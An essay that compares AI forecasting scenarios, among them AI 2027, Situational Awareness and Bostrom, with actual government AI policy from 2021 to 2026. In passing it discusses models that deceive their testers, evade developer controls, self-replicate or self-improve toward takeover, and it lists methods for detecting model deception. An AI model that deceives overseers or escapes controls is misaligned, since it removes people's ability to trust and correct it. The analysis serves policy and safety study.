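# What AI scenarios expected governments to do, compared with AI policy from 2023 to 2025

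## The scenarios, the policy record and how the two can be compared

An AI scenario is a narrative of how artificial intelligence might develop, written as a forecast, a warning or an illustration. Most of the well-known ones lead up to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). Companies and researchers make most of the decisions in these scenarios. Government officials usually either notice nothing until a crisis arrives or take over the leading projects.

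Meanwhile, real governments began to make AI policy. Between 2023 and 2025, national leaders met at summits on AI, several countries set up AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks), and the European Union brought in rules for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. In the United States, one president issued an executive order on AI and the next revoked it, while state legislatures wrote their own laws. Comparing the scenarios with this record can show how well people who thought hard about the technology understood the politics. It can also help readers judge how much to trust their forecasts for 2027 and after, which nobody can check yet.

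### Six texts, 2011 to 2025

The oldest of the six is a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. They met in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital to continue an argument they had begun on a blog in 2008. The Alignment Forum's page on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists their themes as the likelihood of a sudden takeoff in AI ability, the need for a theory of friendly AI, and the future of AGI, brain emulation and self-improving machines, but does not include government among them.

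In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether national authorities would see an explosion in machine intelligence coming. *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes the passage at length. Later forecasts took a more literary form. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted *What 2026 looks like* (2021), an imagined history of each year from 2022 to 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, followed in 2022 with a story that moves decade by decade.

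Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released the book-length *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). Its chapter on government is *IV. The Project*. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a new scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain almost month by month through 2027, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

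| Text | Year | Genre | Part given to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson–Yudkowsky debate | 2011 | Live debate | None among the main themes |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Philosophical analysis | Inattentive at first; might monitor, nationalize or outlaw projects once eminent scientists think superintelligence is near |
| Kokotajlo, *What 2026 looks like* | 2021 | Year-by-year future history | Fights China over chips; passes patchy rules on AI propaganda; gridlock in the West |
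| Hobbhahn's story | 2022 | Speculative story | Overwhelmed officials chase scams and liability disputes and pass no foundational law |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | 2024 | Essay arguing for a forecast | Asleep, then in charge of a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | 2025 | Detailed scenario with two endings | Well informed; tightens security, weighs nationalization and holds off |

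Aschenbrenner treats the two stock parts as stages of one story, in which Washington pays little attention at first and then takes charge. Bostrom also started with intelligence agencies that did not seem to be looking very hard, then considered what they might do once they looked. The officials in *AI 2027* fit neither part well, because they get briefings early, understand a good deal of what they hear, and mostly let the company carry on. A writer can therefore be wrong about when governments start paying attention but right about what they do next, so it makes sense to check the two claims separately.

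### The policy record, 2021 to 2026

- April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI with reporting duties for the largest models.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
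- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models (the most capable general models of their time).
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day in office.
- July 2025: The AI company Anthropic signs a $200 million contract with the Pentagon.
- August 2025: EU duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
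- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- February 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk"; a federal judge later blocks the designation.

The two Pentagon entries are based on FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), which checks the scenario. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that had contributed to the scenario's timeline forecasts.

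### Attention, action, adequacy, durability

The question of whether governments "did something about AI" is too vague to settle, so it helps to split it into four: whether officials discuss a risk (attention), whether they adopt measures (action), whether those measures would reduce the risk (adequacy), and whether the measures survive a change of power (durability).

The expectation that governments will leave advanced AI alone can be tested against Biden's order of October 2023 on three counts: attention, action and durability. The expectation failed on the first two. The order discussed the hazards of these models at length, and it legally required developers to tell the federal government about any training run above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation) and to share the results of their safety tests. The expectation did fairly well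 on durability, because Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, which ended the legal duty to report.

Adequacy is harder to judge, because people who agree on every fact about the order can still disagree about whether it reduced the risk. The order made companies disclose what they were doing, but it gave no official the power to stop a training run or hold back a release. Disclosure will seem a real reduction in risk to someone who thinks the main danger was the government's ignorance, but not to someone who thinks the danger lies in building the systems at all.

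Governments can also act on AI without considering the risk that scenario writers had in mind. The US chip controls of October 2022 were a forceful intervention in AI development, and they affect who can train the largest models. The US government justified them mainly by citing China's military use of advanced computing. The controls are therefore good evidence that the United States would act on AI because of rivalry with China, but they provide almost no evidence that officials worried about losing control of AI.

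### Why the scenarios are hard to score

A writer may include a passive government because the plot needs one, without predicting that governments will be passive. If a story ends with an AI seizing power, someone must have failed to stop it, and the state is an obvious candidate. Kokotajlo described the general problem in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). Most writers, he said, start from an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas reality runs forwards. He instead wrote 2022 first, treated it as settled, wrote 2023 as its continuation, and so on. He still had to invent a good deal, and he fully expected events to diverge quickly from his account.

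*AI 2027* used much the same procedure for its first ending and says that this ending was not written to reach any particular outcome. It added a second ending to show a more hopeful way things could go from roughly the same premises. In the second ending, according to the *AI 2027* summary, the United States merges its leading AI projects and outside researchers come in to help with safety. The government's most effective conduct in the scenario therefore appears in the ending that was written to reach a chosen outcome, so it shows less about what the writers thought likely than the early chapters do.

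Whether a passage can be scored as a forecast also depends on its wording. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim in *Situational Awareness* "not normative, but descriptive", so it can be scored. Bostrom wrote only that a promising project "could" be nationalized and that civilian work "might" be regulated or outlawed. Carrigan finds the passage politically naive, mainly because it assumes that technology firms are not already bound up with the national security apparatus. That is a fair criticism of how Bostrom pictures the industry, but "exaggerated expectations" is too strong a label for statements about what could or might happen. In *AI 2027*, a staffer's memo gives the president options up to full nationalization, which could be mistaken for a forecast. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, states in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that they do not predict nationalization.

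Many of the expectations also hold only if superintelligence is visibly close. Bostrom thought agencies would probably start watching AI researchers "if and when" prestigious scientists commonly believed there was a substantial chance of it arriving soon. Aschenbrenner expected the national project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, but said much depends on when a consensus forms and on warning shots, meaning visible incidents or demonstrations short of catastrophe. If the technology arrives later than expected, the government response may too, so an uneventful year is only weak evidence that the expectations were wrong.

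This can be roughly quantified for *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario, estimates that measurable progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The group calculates that at that rate, the takeoff it had placed within 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Applying the same rate from the scenario's publication in April 2025 moves the month in which the White House grasps what is happening from August 2027 to about November 2028. FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their expected dates for a superhuman AI coder later during 2025, then moved them roughly a year and a half earlier in April 2026.

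Some allowance of this kind is fair, but an expectation can never be proved wrong if it depends on a condition that nobody can date. The explanation behind the expectation is often easier to test. Bostrom attributed the agencies' lack of interest to a widely shared belief that superintelligence was nowhere near. If governments start to act while scientists are still divided over whether it is near, that would count against his explanation, whatever happens later with monitoring or nationalization.

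Finally, a scenario can be tested only against events that came after it was written. When Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, the Commission's proposal was the only entry on the timeline that had already happened. By the time Aschenbrenner wrote, the first five had. He treats the Senate hearings and summits of 2023 as history, calls the American government's engagement impressive for so early a stage, and builds his forecast on it, so the Bletchley Park summit can't be used to refute him.

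Eight of the thirteen events, including the revocation of Biden's order, happened before *AI 2027* was published, which leaves little to score. *AI 2027* describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, but most of its politics comes later. Governments make two large moves before the end of 2026. China's leadership begins to nationalize AI research in the middle of the year, and the US Department of Defense expands its direct contracts with OpenBrain late in the year. One small detail is already wrong. In the scenario, OpenBrain presents its new model to the US AI Safety Institute in February 2027, but the Commerce Department renamed that body in June 2025, dropping the word "safety".

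### What the existing gradings cover

Several people have checked these scenarios against events, but their assessments barely cover politics. The fullest assessment of the 2021 scenario, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), extracts everything that could count as a meaningful prediction from the chapters for 2022, 2023 and 2024, and sorts the resulting 35 claims.

| Verdict | 2022 chapter | 2023 chapter | 2024 chapter | Sum |
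|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly correct | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The sums here differ from the published totals for the three verdicts, which are 19, 8 and 6. These add up to 33, but the printed overall total is 35. A commenter corrected the two wrong figures but wrongly gave the overall total as 37. On the yearly counts, 54 percent of the claims were fully correct, and the share fell from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024.

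The grader also scored each claim from 0 to 2 for correctness and reported an average of 1.43, though the counts in the table give about 1.34. Both averages are high for a text written more than a year before ChatGPT. On the same scale, the research group Arb had given the novelist Isaac Asimov 0.82, though he was predicting 36 years ahead on average. The grader's scores are rough, because they took about an hour and were based mostly on intuition. The grader also revised several after comments from Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

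In assessing what the scenarios expected of governments, the choice of predictions matters more than how the scores were calculated. The three predictions the grader found most impressive concern revenue, model size and training compute. The grader adds that, on a skim, specific technical claims did better than claims about society at large.

Kokotajlo did make some political forecasts. For 2024 he described the United States and China in a full-scale fight over chips, with export controls and tariffs. The fight began earlier than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports in late 2022. He also referred in passing to "Harris' election" in 2024. That error is minor in a text about technology but matters a lot for policy, because Donald Trump won and revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

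His most substantial claims about regulation are about 2026, which is outside the graded years. He wrote that by then various countries would have rules against AI-powered propaganda, but that the rules would be patchy and often poorly enforced. They might cover advertisers but not political campaigns, or Facebook but not the *New York Times*. The United States and many other Western governments would be in gridlock, because their politicians would themselves be products of a polarized media environment shaped by AI. The rules he imagined deal with persuasion, while the EU and California went on to write rules about how companies build or test dangerous models.

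Kokotajlo reviewed the text himself in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). The chip fight is the only policy action he and Collier discuss. He concedes that his forecast about propaganda was basically wrong, though he is very uncertain how much propaganda goes unseen. That concession also weakens his forecast about regulation, since he expected a flood of propaganda to cause both the patchwork and the gridlock. If Western governments did turn out to be fragmented and slow on AI, it was probably for some other reason, which the interview does not discuss.

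*AI 2027* made claims about 2025 that its authors graded in early 2026. For each quantity, such as benchmark scores, revenue or computing power, they estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario. They averaged these estimates within categories first, so that computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. This put overall progress at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, compared with 75 percent for a plain average of the individual predictions. They commented on the rest of the text without scoring it, using phrases such as "seems correct" or "fairly accurate", and judged that most qualitative predictions were on pace.

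Only one sentence in the passages the AI Futures Project reviewed mentions the government. In it, OpenBrain reassures officials that its new model will refuse malicious requests. The project's comment discusses how good real models had become at hacking and biology, but not whether real companies had been giving such reassurances or whether officials believed them.

FutureSearch come closest to checking the scenario's political predictions. In their April 2026 update, they compare passages about the government with real events, and sensibly warn that a story is hard to evaluate for accuracy. Some of the matches are looser than they appear. The update places the Pentagon's growing contracts in the scenario's early 2026, but the scenario had them in late 2026, more than a year after the real contract of July 2025. The update also matches the government's break with Anthropic to a passage in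 which individual employees sympathetic to AI safety lose their posts inside OpenBrain.

The Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defense, also appears in both the scenario and the policy record. In the scenario, the White House plans to use it to take computing power from trailing companies and give it to the leader. In 2026, by FutureSearch's account, the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic remove safety guardrails. The scenario was right about the law and the government's willingness to use it, but the purpose was different.

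## The expectation that governments would not pay attention

Few of the writers who left governments out of their AI scenarios explained why. The reasons turn up in essays, debates and forum threads from the same years, and together they make an argument with three premises:

- Advanced AI will have few visible effects until shortly before it becomes dangerous.
- Officials respond to a new risk only once they can see its effects or experts agree about it.
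- Experts will not agree in time.

If all three premises hold, governments will take no serious measures before the danger arrives, which is the inattention assumption. Most people who shared this assumption relied on only one or two of the premises, and some have proved much more accurate than others.

### A basement without windows

The clearest version of the idea that AI would stay out of sight until the end is in the 2011 Jane Street debate, transcribed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky says there that he and his colleagues tend to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small programming team, much like the AI teams of the time, finds some deep new insights, combines them with published science, and works alone until it has an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI then improves so fast that the rest of the world can't keep up.

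Until that moment officials would have nothing to look at, because the team sells no product and needs no giant data center. When an audience member asked whether the team would really release nothing before it had the thing that would take over the world, Yudkowsky said that was right and added, to laughter, that they "were not planning to have any windows in the basement".

Someone else asked whether government secrecy might concentrate AI in a few hands. Yudkowsky answered that when governments try to develop AI, nothing happens, though he allowed that this might change over the next few decades. He blamed the way they fund research, saying that they want a progress report within two years and that the senior people in the field have often become senior by failing to build AI for the longest time. He was considering governments only as possible builders of AI, and neither he nor Hanson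 went on to ask whether they might regulate other builders.

Hanson gave the basement scenario only a small chance. He argued that innovation comes from many small improvements accumulating across a large community, and that even the places where the Industrial Revolution began needed the wider economy around them. He drew no political conclusion from this, but it implies that officials would be able to see AI developing, because an industry with suppliers, standards and customers grows in public view. The AI industry of 2023 roughly fit that description, although Hanson was wrong to think that machine intelligence would most likely come from scanning human brains and running them as software.

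Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say he used the basement to ask how few insights AI might need, not to forecast who would build it or how openly. He did separate those questions in the debate. But a claim about the number of insights gives no reason to expect inattentive governments, because that expectation depends on the team being hidden.

### Officials who see it coming

In *After critical event W happens, they still won’t believe you* (2013), Yudkowsky assumed that AI would advance in public rather than through a hidden team, and predicted that this would change hardly any minds. Most people would see each breakthrough as another Deep Blue winning at chess or Watson winning a quiz show. The same few people as before would worry about safe AI. Those in power would use the news to argue for policies that already had support. His model was the American argument over inflation, in which members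 of Congress kept pressing the head of the Federal Reserve about rising prices long after the predicted surge had failed to come.

Commenters on the essay offered as counterexamples the Wright brothers' flight, which made people believe in aircraft, and Sputnik, which did the same for space travel. One argued that people had foreseen every big economic effect of a technology, normally several years ahead, and that AI researchers and the elites who listen to them would foresee this one too.

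Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, set out an argument for hope in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013). He did not endorse the argument, and he credited its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. According to the argument, elites (the world's main decision-makers) will probably take safety measures if visible signals precede AI. Such signals probably will precede it, since performance in vision, speech and games mostly improves smoothly. So elites will probably take safety measures, and if they do, all will be well.

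Muehlhauser rejected this argument, which is nearly the opposite of the inattention argument. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10 percent, which is a reason to worry but not a prediction that nobody will notice. He also thought that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and that their safety measures would probably be insufficient. Someone could hold these views and still expect governments to pay close attention.

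In a follow-up, *Elites and AI* (2013), he answered his own question with "probably not" and collected differing views from other people, warning that they did not represent any particular group. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected that, at best, elites would try to slow AI down at the last minute, probably too late to matter. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, thought it would become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that human-level AI was coming, and that governments would grow more concerned as it did.

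The assumption that governments would not pay attention looked strongest around 2021. By then, several companies were openly saying that they meant to build AGI. A participant in an online forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded AI safety research) asked why governments didn't seem to mind. The participant argued that officials would surely investigate a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal, and guessed that they took talk of AGI for marketing. People who replied pointed to firms that planned to settle Mars, replace national currencies or sell fusion power. Governments mostly ignored those ambitions too, and dealt with immediate matters such as rocket launches and tax evasion.

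On this account, officials discount what companies say they will build and respond to what they can already see. Official indifference lasted a little over a year, and the participant had also said that it might be temporary and could end very quickly, particularly in the United States.

### Six criteria and a financial crisis

Muehlhauser also wanted evidence about how elites behave, and MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to study how policy-makers had handled comparable problems. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) sets out six features of AGI that a historical case should share if it is to teach anything:

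- The threat may become serious at a somewhat unpredictable time.
- The world has very limited experience with it.
- A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
- Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

| Case | What Sinick and Muehlhauser concluded |
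|---|---|
| Climate change | Poor analogy, because the harm falls mainly on poor people in poor countries and policy-makers have less at stake |
| 2008 financial crisis | Close enough to give a small reason for concern |
| Geomagnetic storms | Far too small, with expected losses of at most $30 billion a year |
| Eradication of smallpox | Only somewhat analogous, because the disease was thousands of years old when the campaign began |
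| Cyberwarfare | No conclusion; experts disagreed about the size of the risk |
| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Perhaps a surprisingly swift success; worth more study |
| Cuban missile crisis | Many poor decisions by leaders with every reason to avoid war; only a guess |

The study included the financial crisis for three reasons. Its scale was not trivial compared with an AI disaster, since the study puts the losses at about $13 trillion for Americans alone. It hurt a very broad range of people, apparently including many powerful ones, who nonetheless failed to foresee it and coordinate to prevent it. The causes of their failure also seemed likely to recur with AI. Senior figures were overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters, as when Lawrence Summers and others ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing. No existing agency was responsible for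 some risks, so each official could assume that someone else would handle them. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would handle AI risk successfully.

He based the assessment on one book, by the former Federal Reserve vice chairman Alan Blinder. MIRI published after a few cases to get criticism, and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Sinick studied the ozone case, the most likely example of quick success, only superficially, summarizing the first hundred pages of a single history.

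Even if the comparison is accepted in full, the financial crisis only weakly supports the assumption that governments would not pay attention. The United States had several agencies whose sole job was to watch the financial system, and it collapsed while they were watching. The crisis is therefore evidence about whether oversight was adequate rather than whether the government was paying attention. The criteria also describe AGI as a threat with which the world has very little experience, a description that fitted AI less well once the public could try weaker systems.

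### What officials did in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four months later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. More than 1,100 people had signed by March 29, 2023, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, liability rules for harm caused by AI, and more public money for safety research. The labs did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

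On May 16, 2023, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who proposed that the government license the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

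In July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments included testing the security of models before release, sharing information about managing risks and investing in cybersecurity. Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Park summit followed in the autumn.

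No AI disaster preceded the government response. AI had become highly visible, but through a popular and mostly harmless product. In 2023 some of the most prestigious scientists said that superintelligence might be close, while many other AI researchers thought talk of extinction was overblown, and some said so loudly. Bostrom had expected officials to wait for something closer to a consensus, but impressive technology and the worries of eminent scientists were enough for the US and British governments to act. Of the three premises, the one about what officials need before they respond was the least accurate.

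Yudkowsky's 2013 essay did somewhat better. It wrongly predicted that society would fail to distinguish the latest system from Deep Blue and that the circle of worried people would stay as small as before. It was more accurate in expecting powerful people to fit the news into concerns they already had. Blumenthal, for example, took a sentence about human extinction to be about employment.

Even the people who had worried longest about AI were unprepared for public interest in it. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) asks why a community that had foreseen so much of the technology had prepared no tools or plans for persuading a wider public before the spring of 2023. The community had focused on reaching experts in neighboring fields, which makes sense if you don't expect the public or its representatives ever to take an interest.

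### China's rules

China began regulating earlier, and for different reasons. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see in their feeds, took effect in March 2022. The government published draft rules on deepfakes in January 2022, and they took effect a year later. Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023. They required checks on training data and tests for bad outputs before a model's release.

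American safety researchers had promoted that last kind of test and may have had some influence on it. A simpler explanation is that any government that wanted to control what a chatbot says would think of testing it first. The Chinese authorities worry most about outputs they consider politically or socially harmful, and show little concern about catastrophe. However, a 2018 white paper from a state standards institute argued that AI systems that might threaten humans must be regulated, and a 2019 white paper from a standards committee raised the possibility that algorithms might improve themselves.

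The European Commission had likewise proposed its AI Act in 2021, before fear of extinction was a mainstream topic. As with the American chip controls, governments acted for their own reasons, which in these cases were control of information and consumer protection. The inattention argument leaves out such reasons because it is only about whether officials will understand one particular danger.

### Barnett's case and his forecast

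Two days after Biden signed his order, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, declared false the assumption that governments would not pay attention to AI. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, identified this assumption in the basement scenario and in Hobbhahn's 2022 story, in which a malicious user designs a virus with an AI model, about a thousand people die, and the public forgets as fast as it forgets an oil spill. He cited the open letters, the hearing, the order and the summit as evidence against it. He reasoned that governments would respond far more as systems grew more powerful, because they had already responded this much while AI was still relatively harmless and economically tiny.

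Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI capabilities rose, though he did not claim that the rules of 2023 were good enough. He reasoned that people think ahead and often listen to experts, that AI would improve noticeably over years, giving everyone time to study its failures, and that people naturally care about not being killed by AI. He concluded that advocates should stop worrying about whether regulation would come and work on its quality. His cautionary example was the US copyright act of 1998, which made it illegal to break digital locks even where nobody infringed a copyright, and which by some accounts discouraged research in cryptography.

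He also made a forecast that people can check. Some of his readers thought that governments might regulate AI in general but would never deal with a model that deceives its testers. Barnett gave a probability of 60 to 90 percent that the United States would adopt, before 2035, rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He listed what might count:

- testing a model in a simulated world;
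- altering its internal weights, as if to get it drunk, and then questioning it;
- checking its answers with a second model trained as a lie detector;
- searching its internal workings for hidden motives;
- making many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one will expose the others.

If AI transformed the world before 2035, he thought the probability was 75 to 94 percent.

The forecast has more than eight years to run. The closest it has come to being fulfilled is California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the state, including a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls where this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But a duty to report deception after it happens is weaker than a duty to look for it, and the law lets companies choose their own tests. It is also unclear from Barnett's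 wording whether a state law would be enough.

At the federal level, by contrast, Trump revoked Biden's order, and by the end of 2025 Congress had passed no safety requirements for frontier models. A rule of the kind Barnett described could still come, perhaps quickly, given how fast policy changed in 2023. The lower end of his range looks defensible, but the upper end assumed that regulation would keep tightening steadily, which it soon stopped doing. In April 2024, however, he still predicted in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that the default social response to AI would be strong.

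### Whether the response would have come anyway

Judging by the timing of the measures, Barnett thought the language models were their main cause. Several people who replied to him thought he had overlooked their own influence, or that of people like them. Ulrik Horn suggested that governments might be acting because effective altruists had spent years funding and staffing work on AI policy. He cited a think tank survey whose AI ranking placed the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute above Chatham House, the long-established British foreign affairs institute. Another respondent cautioned against relying on the ranking but agreed that this earlier work had made it easier for scientists like Hinton and Bengio to read the arguments and voice their concerns.

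Events in 2023 could plausibly have gone differently. ChatGPT might have persuaded officials that AI was helpful and easy to control, and respected academics might have declined to sign a one-sentence statement about extinction. China and the EU provide the best available evidence of what governments would have done without the advocates, who had much less influence on the first rules there. Both regulated AI, but neither began with catastrophic risk. That suggests that governments would have regulated AI in some form anyway, but that the advocates had considerable influence on the parts of American and British policy aimed at the most dangerous future models. One of Barnett's critics made much the same distinction, guessing that without such influence the White House would have stayed closer to its earlier blueprint for an AI bill of rights.

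The dispute matters less for judging the scenarios than for deciding what to do next. Concerned researchers and their donors already existed when the scenarios were written, and a realistic story had to include them, so a writer who predicted inattention was wrong, whoever deserves the credit. Anyone deciding what to do next has more reason to care, because a response that depends on advocates can fade if they relax.

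### Weak measures and a trend that turned

Other critics accepted that governments were now paying attention but doubted that it would help. Harrison Durland, replying to Barnett, asked how often a burst of political talk leads to real action. He feared that governments would delay and weaken their measures or direct them at lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis. Another reader, Greg Colbourn, worried that a moratorium had not been under consideration at Bletchley Park. Samuel Martin offered a counterexample. Britain's new AI Safety Institute planned to test whether models could deceive their operators or replicate on their own, though nobody had yet seen a model deceive in the way that worried researchers most.

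That is a success for Barnett's side, because it concerns the danger that skeptics thought officials would miss. Martin also offered an explanation for governments' earlier inaction. People who found the danger obvious in 2021 saw governments doing nothing and inferred that governments were incapable. He thought officials had probably just not found it obvious, and that once they did, they would act on it in some way, though not necessarily well.

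Some people who did not want AI stopped also doubted that the measures were strong enough. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the companies' promises in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) as a valuable first step, but said they had to lead to binding rules. The only binding US federal step that followed was the short-lived reporting requirement in Biden's order.

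One reply to Barnett had warned that the trend might not continue smoothly and could even reverse. Another writer worried in 2023 that the advocates had succeeded too early, because if dangerous AI was still fifteen to forty years away, attention might fade before it was needed. The reversal came much sooner and for a different reason. A new president who had campaigned against the order took office when AI was more impressive and prominent than ever.

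By 2025 Yudkowsky no longer relied on an invisible project. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares say that as of August 2025 governments had yet to muster "anything approaching a serious response". In Washington they often met policy-makers who believed the companies had their systems under control, while in the industry they met people who believed regulation would take care of the problem. They cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that the higher it got, the more likely humanity was to rally. An adviser told them in June 2025 that most of Congress did not seem to believe companies that said they were building superintelligence.

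Their account resembles what Sinick found in the financial crisis, where each party thought the danger was someone else's responsibility. It also repeats the 2021 guess that officials hear talk of AGI as marketing. But their verdict depends mostly on what they mean by "serious". Yudkowsky and Soares think the world must stop building superintelligence altogether, and by that standard a reporting rule or a testing institute barely counts. Their complaint is that governments have done too little, which could be true even if governments have paid AI a good deal of attention.

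### Whether the scenarios changed what they predicted

A forecast that governments will neglect AI may help to prevent that neglect. Barnett drew on Stefan Schubert, who in 2016 used the term "sleepwalk bias" for the habit of underestimating how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Schubert thought the bias arose partly because people confuse predictions with warnings. Few people are moved by a warning that disaster will follow if nobody acts, since somebody usually does act. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming, and can lead people to take the action that prevents it. If forecasts of neglect helped prompt governments to act, it would be unfair to fault the forecasters for being wrong.

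There is little direct evidence that they did. The advocates' influence in 2023 ran mainly through institutes, open letters and conversations with officials, and it is hard to isolate what any one story contributed. The best-documented case of an official reading a scenario came later, in May 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast. That paper, *AI 2027*, was then less than two months old.

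*AI 2027* reached Vice President Vance within weeks of its publication, and he said that he was worried about the subject. Asked whether the United States could lead a pause if AI began to slip out of control, he said that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. His answer was close to the reasoning of the fictional officials in *AI 2027*, who are reluctant to slow OpenBrain down because a Chinese project is only months behind. The scenario had no visible effect on policy, and in December 2025 the administration moved against state AI laws.

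## The expectation that only a crisis would move governments

The Trump administration moved against state AI laws, and Anthropic later announced a model that it said was too dangerous to release to the public. Six months after moving against the state laws, the administration invited AI companies to show the government their most powerful models. It put the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying service, in charge of deciding which models qualified.

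Writers on AI risk had argued for years about whether such an event would move governments to act when arguments had not. They often talked past each other because they didn't separate three questions: whether the event would convince everyone, whether governments would act on it, and whether they would still be acting a year later.

### Smoke, oil spills and fright

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups didn't react or report it, even after they started coughing. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10 percent of the time. Each person tries to look calm while checking whether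 anyone else is worried, so everyone sees only calm faces.

A fire alarm gets people to leave even though, as Yudkowsky pointed out, it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. It works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that AGI would produce many warning signs but never the equivalent of an alarm, because people could always dispute what a given advance meant. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that chess had been easier to automate than people thought, and a skeptic could say the same of any later feat. Experts could not be relied on to settle the dispute either. In 1901, two years before he helped build a working airplane, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away.

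Yudkowsky would be refuted only if, after some milestone short of AGI, informed skeptics stopped disputing that AGI is near and that it is time to act. His essay was aimed mostly at researchers who said it was too early to work on safety, and it makes no forecast about legislation. A president can sign an order without agreement among computer scientists, so such an order would not refute him.

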